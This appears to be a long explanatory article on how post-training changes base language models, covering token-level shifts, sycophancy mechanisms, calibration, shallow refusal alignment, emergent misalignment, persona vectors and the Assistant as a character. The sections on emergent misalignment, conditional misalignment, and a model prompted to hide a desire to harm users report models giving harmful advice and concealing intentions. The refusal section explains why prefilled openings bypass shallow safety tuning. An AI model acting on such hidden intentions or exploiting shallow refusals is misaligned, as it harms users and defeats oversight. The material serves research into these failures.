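A chat model usually has the same architecture and vocabulary as its base model, so researchers can give both models the same text and compare their predictions token by token or their activations layer by layer. Nearly all of these comparisons use openly released models, because the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their base models. Most of the models compared date from 2023 and 2024, and their post-training was much shorter than is now common.

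### Which tokens change

Before they wrote the URIAL prompt, Lin and colleagues measured how much tuning had changed the choice of each token. They had a chat model reply to 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable next token. For each token in a reply, they gave the base model the instruction and the preceding part of the reply, and checked how highly it ranked that token.

With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the token the chat model produced was also the base model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and was among its three most likely at 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% were classed as shifted. Shifted positions were also rare in two other pairs of models, whose chat versions had only been instruction-tuned.

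The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words hardly shifted. In one reply about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were mostly the base model's top predictions too. The base model could also write the answer fluently on its own once its context contained "Thank you for asking! The".

Most of the shifts came early. After about five tokens, the chat model's token already ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's list, and the KL divergence between the two models kept falling as the reply went on.

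These figures make the two models look more alike than their replies do. The base model had the chat model's reply in its context, which works much like a prompt, so the test measures whether the base model would continue that reply in the same way, not whether it would write the reply itself. Many tokens are also easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word, and any two competent models would agree on them. A few disagreements are enough to produce a different text. If the base model agreed at each position with a probability of 0.777, independently of the others, it would match 20 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time.

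### Supplying only the tokens that change

If tuning mainly affects a small share of the tokens, a base model should behave like a chat model once something else supplies those tokens. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tested this on larger models in *Nudging*. They first repeated the ranking analysis and found that base and chat models disagree mostly where the base model gives its top token a low probability. On school mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model disagreed with its chat version more than 90% of the time when that probability was below 0.1. The probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones.

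The researchers therefore had a large base model write the reply, with a small chat model supplying the next word whenever the probability of the base model's top token fell below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. The small model wrote about 10% of the tokens. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Family (large and small model) | Large base model | Small chat model | Both together | Large chat model |
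|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In one math problem, 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a basketball team, 26 of them were called back, and the model had to work out how many didn't make it. The Llama 2 base model immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. When a small chat model supplied the opening "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the problem in steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

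The results were more striking on puzzles that require joining the last letters of several words. The large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of them and the small chat model 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%. The small model could hardly have supplied an ability it lacked, so the large base model must already have been able to solve the puzzles. However, the base models had received an instruction but no worked examples, so many of their failures were probably the usual failures to answer at all, and a good prompt might have closed part of the gap.

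Chat tuning can also hide an ability. In another puzzle, several people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model has to say which side is up. The large Llama and Gemma chat models tended to reply that the chance was 50%, presumably because people usually say that about coins. The combined models outperformed these chat models by 19 and 31 percentage points.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

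Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used the same ranking method to compare two kinds of training on reasoning problems. In one, the model learned to imitate worked solutions. In the other, it wrote eight solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning made the correct ones more likely. Both started from models that had already had post-training, so the figures measure what each added to those models, not the difference between a base model and a chat model.

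| | Starting model's first choice | Second or third choice | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The words that shifted after imitation included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", which partly reflect how the training problems were phrased. After reinforcement learning, the shifted words were more often calculation terms, such as "count", "sum" and "operation".

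Reinforcement learning changed far fewer tokens than imitation but improved the scores more. Qwen3-8B, one of the three models in the study, initially averaged 60.2 on general reasoning, compared with 61.7 after imitation and 63.8 after reinforcement learning. Its programming score was initially 44.6, compared with 44.8 after imitation and 48.0 after reinforcement learning. The share of shifted tokens is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model's abilities have changed.

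The difference arises because a model trained by imitation has to learn another writer's wording along with the method, while reinforcement learning only changes the probabilities of solutions the model already writes. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because imitation ran for about 1,500 steps, and reinforcement learning ran for 190 at one-fifth the learning rate. The reward was also for correct answers, and reinforcement learning on human preferences, which often depend on style, might well affect more tokens, and different ones.

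### Features that only the chat model uses

Token rankings show a network's output but not how its internal processing has changed. Researchers can study the processing with a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two models using one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to appear with a particular kind of text, such as a question about feelings.

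For each token, the crosscoder looks for a short list of active features that can approximately rebuild the activations of both models. Leaving out a constant term, it fits

a_base ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

a_chat ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Here a_base and a_chat are the two models' activations, and each f measures how active a feature is. At any given token, f is zero for most features. The vectors b and c describe how the same feature appears in the base model and the chat model, respectively. If b₁ and c₁ are about equally long, both models use the first feature. If b₁ is close to zero and c₁ is not, only the chat model seems to use it.

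Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the original version of this method often mislabelled features as chat-only. Its training penalised long vectors, so a feature that the base model used only weakly could end up with no base vector. The crosscoder could also rebuild the same concept in the base model from a combination of other features. The researchers tested how well each of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features explained the base model's activations, and found that most weren't specific to the chat model. They then trained a crosscoder that limits how many features can be active and doesn't penalise the length of the vectors. Most of its chat-only features passed the same test.

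They applied it to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and many of the chat-only features had a clear meaning:

- One was strongly active when a user asked the model "When were you scared?", and much more weakly for "When are people scared?"
- Another was active when the user stated something false.
- Several concerned refusals, and they responded to different causes. One was active for requests for harmful instructions. Another reacted to a hostile remark about French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb.
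- Others responded to jokes, to requests with missing information and to the length of reply that the user wanted.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. This fits the evidence that refusals depend on information gathered at those tokens, and suggests that other chat behaviour does too.

To find out whether the features affect what the model writes, the researchers ran the chat model on 512 conversations but replaced its middle-layer activations with those of the base model. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's normal ones. The divergence was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens they counted as over whole replies. (They left out the very first token of each reply.)

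Adding all the crosscoder's features to the hybrid removed 78% of the early divergence and 59% of the divergence over whole replies. Adding the more specific half of the 3,176 most chat-specific features removed 50% of the early divergence, and adding the other half removed 6%. Using the chat model's activations on the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the more specific half.

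The crosscoder describes the start of a reply much better than the rest. Over whole replies, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. It also doesn't show whether the model learned a concept in post-training or already had it and now activates it in new places. For example, the feature for harmful requests could be a general concept of crime from pretraining that now activates at the end of a user's turn.

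### Sycophancy before chat tuning

For one behaviour, researchers have traced the same components in both models. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice science questions that a chat model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong option, for example by saying "I believe the answer is (B)". They looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 1,024 of them.

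They first ran the model without the user's opinion and saved each attention head's output at the last token of the prompt. They then ran it with the opinion and swapped in the saved outputs, one head at a time. If the model moved back towards the correct answer, that head had been carrying the user's influence. They scored this effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full return to the original answer).

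One group of attention heads, in the first half of the network, carried the user's opinion to the end of the prompt. A second group, in later layers, then retrieved an answer, and the opinion biased which answer it retrieved. Swapping in the saved outputs of four heads in the first group reduced the share of sycophantic answers on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search in the base version of Llama 3.1. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest answer heads were the same in both models. Post-training therefore built on an existing mechanism and strengthened part of it. The chat model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the chat model and 0.051 in the base model. For its ten strongest answer heads, the averages were 0.118 and 0.117.

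The doubling may overstate the general change, since the researchers chose these heads for their strength in the chat model. Across all the early heads, a given effect in the base model corresponded to an effect about a third larger in the chat model.

Such heads help the base model predict text. When a document says "The answer is (B)" and later begins "The answer is (", the next letter is usually B. The test used this wording because the researchers couldn't use "I believe" with the base model, which has no settled convention about who "I" is. They gave the chat model the same impersonal wording to keep the comparison fair. They therefore found that the base model tends to repeat a stated answer, and it only makes sense to call this sycophancy when there is a user to agree with.

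Judges who favour agreeable replies could easily strengthen a tendency like this during preference training. The experiment doesn't show that they did, because it compared only the base model and the finished chat model, not the stages between. It also covered only opinions that name an answer. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the heads responsible in the chat model were mostly different.

### Worse predictions of ordinary text

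Post-training makes a model worse at the task it learned in pretraining. The standard measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( average of −log P(word | preceding text) )

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) measured perplexity on about 80 million words of web pages, books, academic papers, encyclopedia articles and code.

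| Family | 7B base model | 7B chat model | 13B base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.86 | 13.91 | 8.77 |
| OLMo 2 | 9.80 | 12.76 | 8.76 |

The increase in perplexity means that the chat model typically assigns the actual next word a probability about 29% lower than the base model does for Llama 2, and about 23% lower for OLMo 2. In both families, chat tuning raised perplexity by roughly three to four times as much as moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered it.

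Some improvements don't show up in the average. Tjuatja and Neubig also searched for narrow kinds of text on which one model consistently did better. Of the 26 they found for the two Llama models, the chat model did better on 17. It was better at predicting conversational phrases and common grammatical constructions, while the base model was better at predicting source details and the formatting of archives. The chat version of OLMo 2 was better at predicting set phrases such as "have a word with".

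This loss matters little to someone who wants a recipe, but more for uses that depend on the model's probabilities. For example, a researcher estimating how surprising a sentence would be to human readers, or generating realistic samples of ordinary writing, would usually do better with the base model. Some of the increase in perplexity may come from overconfidence rather than lost knowledge, because perplexity rises steeply when a model gives almost all the probability to one word and the text continues with another.

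### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, the error is 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

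OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4 less well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they raise accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of error.

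The template's effect may be related to who appears to have given the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Ordinary users always get the tuned model with the template, which is the combination with the largest error.

It is less clear which stage of training worsens calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, measuring calibration on the meaning of the answers rather than their exact wording. The base model and a version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also been through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

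The paper's explanation is that pretraining and instruction tuning both use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies in the training data, and DPO's loss does not have this property. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70%, and A is correct on 70% of similar questions. If preference training gives A a reward one point higher than the alternative, with a β of 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.4. This raises the model's probability for A to about 95%, although A is still correct only 70% of the time.

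But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning by itself can cause overconfidence. Open models became visibly overconfident on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, whatever tuning data their developers had used. The two results may be compatible. A loss that rewards honest probabilities does so only for text like the training data, and the example answers used in tuning rarely express much doubt or include many four-option exam questions. The first paper also measured the meaning of answers, while the second measured performance on a multiple-choice test.

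Label smoothing, the second paper's remedy, sets the target probability for the token in the example answer slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. This reduced calibration error for every model tested and had almost no effect on accuracy, so at least part of the loss of calibration is avoidable.

*Trained on Tokens* found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first. Someone who compares a chat model that reasons with a base model that doesn't could therefore blame tuning for an effect of the reasoning. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examined a different kind of calibration, whether a model's uncertainty while it writes matches its loss on human text. Instruction tuning seemed to reduce the mismatch in most model families. Llama 3 was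 the exception, and the researchers suspected a problem with its tokenizer settings.

Tuning can also make a model's confidence depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gave Llama 2 several paraphrases of each question and separated the variation in answers due to random token sampling from the variation due to paraphrasing. The variation due to paraphrasing was consistently larger in the chat model than in the base model. The paper suggests that post-training, which is meant to make models understand requests, overfits to particular wordings.

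Benchmarks often reward overconfidence as well. Most give zero marks for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by benchmark score will tend to keep the one that guesses.

### Less variety

By magnifying a slight bias in the judges, preference training also reduces variety. Suppose a base model tells each of ten equally good jokes with a probability of 10%. Judges prefer one of them to each of the others 55% of the time, which gives it a reward 0.2 higher. With a β of 0.05, the optimal model tells that joke about 86% of the time. Someone who asks ten times would hear, on average, between six and seven different jokes from the base model and between two and three from the tuned one.

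This narrowing can help with factual questions, because the unlikely answers it removes are mostly wrong, but with jokes, stories, research ideas or simulated survey responses it removes some of what the user wanted. It can also make a model's confidence misleading, since a model that nearly always gives the same answer will seem very sure of it. *Mapping from Meaning* describes RLHF as "collapsing" a model's output distribution and treats this as a cause of miscalibration.

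Real models don't always lose variety in this way. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested whether models' probabilities match statistics about the US population. One question was whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no" with the proportions in a national survey. On their scale, 0 means no better than giving every answer the same probability, and 100 means indistinguishable from the survey.

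Plečko and colleagues found that instruction tuning did not substantially change scores overall, with some models improving and others getting worse. If tuning always pushed the probabilities towards a single answer, scores should have fallen for every model. However, even the best instruction-tuned models averaged only 22 points on the simpler questions, so they had little knowledge of this kind to lose. A one-word answer to a survey question is also a weak test of variety in longer replies, where a model has many more ways to repeat itself.

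### Is alignment tuning superficial?

Zhou and colleagues used LIMA's results with 1,000 examples to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with users. Lin and colleagues considered their token rankings direct evidence for this hypothesis.

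The claim about knowledge has good support for the models these researchers studied. The factual words in chat replies were mostly the base model's top predictions. A large base model came close to its chat version when a much smaller model supplied a tenth of the tokens. In Llama 3.1, the attention heads that retrieve answers had almost exactly the same effect before and after tuning.

The hypothesis is much weaker as a claim about current models. Developers now use long reinforcement learning to teach mathematics, programming and tool use, and none of these comparisons followed a pure base model through such training. *The Imitation Game* comes closest. In that paper, the training that improved reasoning the most shifted only 0.2% of tokens, so a model can gain real ability even when few tokens shift.

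Changing only a few tokens can have large effects, because early tokens steer the rest of the reply. Refusals are the clearest example. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave chat models 330 harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

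The researchers then gave the same requests to the base models and wrote the first few words of each reply for them. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
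| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The training data of base models contains many refusals, and few people write "I apologize, but I cannot" and then do what they were asked. A base model can therefore complete a refusal without any safety training, but it does not have a high probability of starting one.

The Llama figures also give a rough idea of how much of the chat model's safety comes from its opening words. If the base model began with a refusal 96.1% of the time and otherwise behaved as usual, it would give harmful replies to between 5% and 18% of the requests, depending on the wording of the refusal, instead of 68.6%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the opening, but the chat model gave no harmful replies at all, so tuning must also have changed something later in the reply.

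Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the probabilities. They took harmful answers written by another model and measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once the opening of a harmful answer is in place, a chat model therefore predicts the rest much as its base model would.

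The researchers traced this pattern to the way developers train refusals. People who write example answers rarely start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so instruction-tuning data contains almost no such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so the training has little to correct.

The tuning is shallow in that it mostly affects the start of the reply, but it has a large effect on what users receive. It also makes the model's safety depend on a few tokens. To address this, Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. After this training, the chat model differed more from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers, and it often resisted several common attacks better.

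## The Assistant as a character the model writes

A base model can write in the voices of many different people. On one influential view, a chat model predicts the turns of one more character, the Assistant, and post-training mostly determines what that character is like. This view would help explain why tuning reuses so much of the base model. Developers can also use it to predict how a model will behave in situations they never trained it for.

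### Network, character and product

Names such as "Claude" and "ChatGPT" can refer to the network, which computes next-token probabilities, or to the Assistant, a character that has a personality in roughly the way Hamlet does. They can also refer to the chat system, the product that combines the network with a system prompt, filters and tools.

The distinction helps locate faults. If a filter blocks a harmless question, the product is at fault. If a model can't count the letters in "strawberry", the network probably lacks the ability, whatever character it is writing. Flattery is a trait of the character, though developers can try to change it in more than one place. OpenAI responded to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o by first rewriting the system prompt and then going back to the earlier network.

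Marks and colleagues also use the distinction to decide when psychological language is appropriate. They are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to a network, but think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do to characters in a novel.

### How the idea developed

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network trained only on text can represent something about the people who wrote it. Inferring what a writer probably believes and intends helps predict the next word. These inferences can shape the text the model generates, much as intentions shape what a person writes.

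In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus compared the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both people and rocks, and the fact that people have goals doesn't mean the laws do. The network, in janus's terms, is a simulator, and the characters it produces are simulacra.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues compared a chat model to an improv performer, because the model doesn't commit to one well-defined role in advance. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new turn rules some of them out.

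In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) complained that developers had left the Assistant badly underwritten. They had networks play a kind of AI that didn't yet exist but said little about what it was like, so the networks had to fill in the rest. Someone in the discussion below the essay suggested not teaching the Assistant to think of itself as a next-token predictor, since that describes the network and not the character.

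Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the general idea, but they gave it a name, the persona selection model, and a more precise form. Pretraining gives the network a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, and each training example serves as evidence about which is right. In the notation of Bayes' rule, if the Assistant gives the reply y to the input x, the probability of a hypothesis h becomes

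P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the odds are 1:99 that the Assistant is malicious rather than conscientious. A malicious programmer puts a security hole in a piece of code half the time, and a conscientious one does so 1% of the time. One example of insecure code then raises the odds to 50:99, and a second raises them to about 25:1. If the user had asked for a security hole, both programmers would write one about equally often, and the odds would stay at 1:99.

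The persona selection model allows the Assistant to have skills that no character in the pretraining text has. For example, none of those characters knows Anthropic's format for tool calls, so the network has to learn in post-training that the Assistant does. The Assistant can also vary, because training leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. A model can also drop the character altogether. Chat models asked to repeat one word many times have ended up producing text that resembled their pretraining data.

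### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes and didn't warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational.

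In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They trained copies of GPT-4o on these sets and tested each copy with 44 questions. Every set of wrong answers produced a misaligned model, and the correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

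Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect. A reward is a single number with far less information than an example answer, so the researchers suspected that the training had drawn on something already present in the network. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

To look for it, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks one model's activations into features, much as a crosscoder does for two models. They trained it on pretraining text, then picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. They tested each by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made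 the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other features with strong effects concerned sarcasm.

The effect also occurs in models other than OpenAI's. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards.

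The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a simpler explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

A sceptic could also say that the character account explains too much. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if the models had stayed harmless, the account's supporters could have claimed that result too. However, many of the training examples didn't look like ordinary slips, because they added a vulnerability for no apparent reason. Supporters would also find it harder to claim both possible outcomes of a related experiment. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to claim that the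 United States had 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

The calculation with the two programmers predicts the harmless result with educational requests. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed a training technique that works in a similar way in *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, they added a system prompt that asked for the unwanted trait, and they left it out when they tested the model. In one experiment, all the example answers were in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often still in capitals.

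For emergent misalignment, the prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Models trained with it still learned to write insecure code but showed much less of the broader misalignment. A prompt that described a coding assistant without mentioning errors did not reduce the misalignment. The researchers think the malicious prompt makes the bad answers less surprising. If the network already gives an answer a high probability, the loss is low, so training puts little pressure on the network to change the Assistant in general.

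But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that a GPT-4.1 model trained on the educational examples showed significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. Models trained with inoculation prompts had a similar weakness. Even an innocent system prompt could trigger misalignment if it resembled the one used in training.

Mixing in good data also hid the problem without removing it. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same prompt, it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code.

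These results also cast doubt on whether misalignment is as easy to cure as it appeared. Wang and colleagues had fixed a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, judging by the standard questions. But coding cues could still bring the bad behaviour back in misaligned models after training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Dubiński and colleagues, who ran this test, suggest that models learn "conditional personas". This is compatible with a range of possible Assistants, but it makes the character less useful for predicting behaviour, because a developer has to know which cues select which version.

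### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025, not the Chen group that traced sycophantic agreement) found that directions in a network's activations correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. As Lambert explains, their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares the average activations when the model shows the trait with those when it doesn't, and the difference is the persona vector:

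v = average(a with the trait) − average(a without it)

Adding α × v to the activations strengthens the trait if α is positive and suppresses it if α is negative. Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a model without changing it. Marks and colleagues note that prompts and training both shift a model along the same vectors, as one would expect if training selects a character much as a prompt does.

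Persona vectors appear long before chat tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. Post-training changed how strongly the traits appeared, and most of the suppression of the traits happened during DPO. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions, which classifiers could read from base models' activations as accurately as from those of their chat versions.

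### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they used five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge model removed the replies that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest.

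They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant close to the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average over all the roles, which gave nearly the same direction.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen, assigned the role of a debugger, normally gave its name as Qwen when a user asked. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

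The researchers tested whether the axis predates chat tuning by extracting it from two tuned models and using it to steer their base versions as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. Much of the Assistant's character therefore seems to come from helpful human professionals, with the idea of being an AI added in post-training.

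In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant's end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the model's own nature. Harmful replies were very rare near the Assistant's end and became more common further away. Moving away isn't harmful in itself, since angel and demon characters are about equally far from the Assistant.

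Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models in place with a method they call activation capping. If h is the activation, v the axis and τ the lowest permitted position along it, the software replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v is the current position. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v, which moves the position up to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to provoke them, without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

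### A prediction about base models

Most of this evidence came before the persona selection model was named, so the model explains results that were already known. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tested a new prediction. If the Assistant is a character that the base model can already represent, the base model should be able to recognise the Assistant from its writing, even when the Assistant is hiding something.

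Amram gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model a system prompt that described a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpful, harmless and honest for now. The model answered 300 everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier. After Amram had filtered out anything suspicious, the answers looked ordinary. The base model then calculated the probability of each answer x to question q under two descriptions of the assistant, A (secretly harmful) and B (neutral):

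Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

A single answer gives little evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. A set from the secretly harmful model scored higher than a set from the ordinary model 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1, which was asked directly which prompt was behind each answer, scored 48%, and the chat model that had written the answers scored 36%. A Qwen base model also detected Olmo's hidden intention, with a score of 82%.

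Part of the signal is less specific than this suggests. A vague description of an assistant with some hidden intention worked just as well, and it also picked out answers from a model that had only been told to love owls. The signal may mostly reflect an unusual system prompt. Given specific descriptions, however, the base model could tell secret harm from a secret wish for friendship 88% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that base and chat models share their representations of characters, but it doesn't show that a base model would recognise an intention that came from training rather than a prompt.

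### What else might be behind the character

Even if the Assistant is a character, understanding it may not be enough to predict everything a chat model does. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities and are unsure which is right.

Some people picture the network as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, behind a friendly mask. On this view, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. This is possible in principle. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to win at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without human games to imitate, so their goal-directed play can't have come from a character in a text.

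The most suggestive evidence in chat models comes from a test in which Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, it would write a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. The model was writing the user's words, so the preference affected text that wasn't the Assistant's.

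The opposite view is that the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. The best argument for it is that a network that can already model all kinds of goal-directed people has little need to develop goals of its own. Post-training mostly rewards text a helpful person might write, and adapting an existing character is the easiest way to produce it. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Chat models also tend to behave like base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file.

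Supporters of this view can explain the coin flip as leakage, meaning that training on the Assistant's preferences also affects the other characters. But a network with leakage is no longer a pure predictor of text, and researchers using crosscoders have found some features that only chat models use. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the view, in which post-training only selects among existing characters, is too strong for the evidence.

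A third possibility is that the network learns a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could write an Assistant who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The user would still get a false impression in the second case, even though the character isn't lying.

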